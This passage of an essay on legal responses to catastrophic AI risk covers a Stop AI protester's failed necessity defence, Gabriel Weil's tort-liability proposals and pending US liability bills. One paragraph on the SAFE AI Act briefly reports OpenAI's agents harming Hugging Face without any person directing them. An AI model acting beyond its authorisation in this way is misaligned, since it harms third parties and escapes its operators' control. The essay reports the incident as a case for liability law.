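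Protesters who plead necessity usually fail because they had legal alternatives, such as voting, lobbying or suing. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit went further and ruled out the defence in federal cases where people break one law to protest about a different policy. Some state courts have been more willing to allow it. In 2019 a Washington appeals court held that a man who had shut off an oil pipeline had the right to argue to a jury that climate change made his action necessary.

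The San Francisco court let Kaufmyn call Russell as an expert witness. It is unclear whether Judge Michael Begert formally told the jurors that they could acquit her on grounds of necessity, though ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reported that they were not convinced her fear justified breaking the law. They found her guilty of all four misdemeanours. Because of free speech concerns, Begert then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She reported to jail in August, and Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) described her as the first person jailed for protesting against AI.

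Kaufmyn said the verdict surprised her, given Russell's testimony. But the jurors could have believed everything he said and still convicted her, because chaining one door for part of a day was unlikely to prevent extinction and she could have protested from the pavement. An acquittal would not have restricted OpenAI, because the company was not on trial. Kaufmyn now plans to lobby the city's supervisors, the kind of legal alternative that prosecutors point to in these cases.

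### Making companies pay for the risk

A plaintiff who sues after an accident avoids most of the difficulty over standing. The prospect of such suits can also change what a company does beforehand. Under a common test in negligence law, a company is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected loss is 0.01 × $10 trillion, or $100 billion. But a developer worth $1 trillion cannot pay more than that, so its expected liability is at most 0.01 × $1 trillion, or $10 billion. Spending $20 billion on a safety programme that removed the risk would save society five times that amount in expected losses, but a developer that considered only its own money would refuse to pay for it.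 Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The problem is worst for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should add punitive damages when AI causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse. Punitive damages go beyond the victim's loss and usually punish malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would instead use them to make the company pay in advance for the risk of harm too large for it to compensate afterward.

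In the illustration, that part is 1 percent of the $9 trillion the company could not pay, or $90 billion. Suppose the same weakness in the model also has a 10 percent chance of causing a lesser accident with $100 million in damage. To make the company expect to pay the missing $90 billion, a court would have to add $900 billion ($90 billion ÷ 0.10) to the bill for the lesser accident. The company could just about afford that. If the lesser accident had only a 5 percent chance, the court would have to add $1.8 trillion, far more than the company could pay. The method therefore works only if lesser accidents are much more likely than catastrophes, and with these numbers they must be at least nine times as likely.

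The example also shows a legal obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and $900 billion is 9,000 times the victim's loss. Weil could reply that the damages would charge the company for the risk to everyone else, not punish it for one victim's injury, but a court would have to accept this new purpose for punitive damages. Legislation might make that easier, although it could not remove a constitutional limit.

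Weil would support the punitive damages with two other changes. His summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, criticises current law for requiring victims to prove negligence. *Your AI Breaks It?* would instead apply strict liability to developers, as the law already does to people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, he would also require developers to carry more insurance the more dangerous their models could be. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect the models and charge careless companies more. Anthropic's warning to investors suggests that insurers could cover only part of the risk.

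One objection is that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits, and so remove the warnings those accidents provide, without becoming any less likely to cause a catastrophe. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepted that this could happen, but replied that damages should depend heavily on how closely the two dangers are linked. A company would then pay most for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. This is sensible in principle, but the court would also have to estimate how close the link is, which nobody has measured.

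The most serious problem with the proposal seems to be that someone has to tell the court how likely the catastrophe was and how bad it would have been, which is roughly the evidence that Russell was unable to defend. A judge could reject those figures after an accident for the same reasons that Gonzalez Rogers rejected them before one. Weil's other two changes are easier to defend because they don't require a jury to estimate these figures. Strict liability requires only proof that the model caused the damage, and insurers are used to setting prices under uncertainty.

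Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would give tort law a smaller role, filling gaps until regulators take over. Weil (2024) answered in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. A developer knows more about its models than a regulator does, and liability would give it a financial reason to look for dangers that no rule mentions. But a company that expects to make a fortune or be first to AGI may accept a small chance of bankruptcy, and only a rule that applies before release can stop such a company in time.

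### What legislators might change

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on extreme risks, published a model state bill that would adopt part of this approach. Victims of a catastrophe could claim compensation from a frontier developer without proving negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. The bill would also let them sue together and give them six years from discovering the injury, twice as long as Musk had for his trust claim. OpenAI has supported an Illinois bill that would instead limit developers' liability. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) says the bill would protect developers from suits over disasters, such as ones that kill or seriously injure 100 people, if they had published safety reports and did not act intentionally or recklessly.

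Members of Congress have proposed changes in both directions:

| Proposal | Form | What it would do to liability |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, late 2026 | Make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, 2025 | Apply product liability law to AI systems |
| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft, March 2026 | Give developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm |
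| RISE Act | Senate bill, 2025 | Protect developers from some suits if they disclose how they trained and specified their models |

None of these is law. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The AI LEAD Act would settle whether a chatbot is a product, a point the families suing OpenAI still have to win. The US attorney general, state attorneys general and private individuals could all sue under the act, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a business that had deployed its model might have to pay instead, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. That would help victims of ordinary accidents but do little after a $10 trillion disaster, because most businesses that use a model are much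 smaller than the company that made it.

Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that the Trump America AI Act would override certain state rules on AI while leaving room for general consumer protection laws like the one Florida is using. The RISE Act would give AI developers legal protection in return for transparency, and VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) called it the first stand-alone bill of its kind. Outsiders would learn more about the models, but some people harmed by them would lose the right to sue.

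The SAFE AI Act is the most relevant to catastrophic risk. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described the draft in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The draft's liability rule seems to fit the Hugging Face attack closely, because OpenAI's agents harmed another company without any person telling them to. Hugging Face might have to prove under existing law that OpenAI was careless, whereas the draft would presumably let it concentrate on what the agents did and the cost of the damage.

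This would still be liability for something that had already happened. The draft addresses future harm by placing government evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government limit how fast models' abilities grow. An agency with those powers could act without showing that it faced a "certainly impending" injury, and it could revise a limit as models changed. The draft had one Republican backer in early December 2026, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
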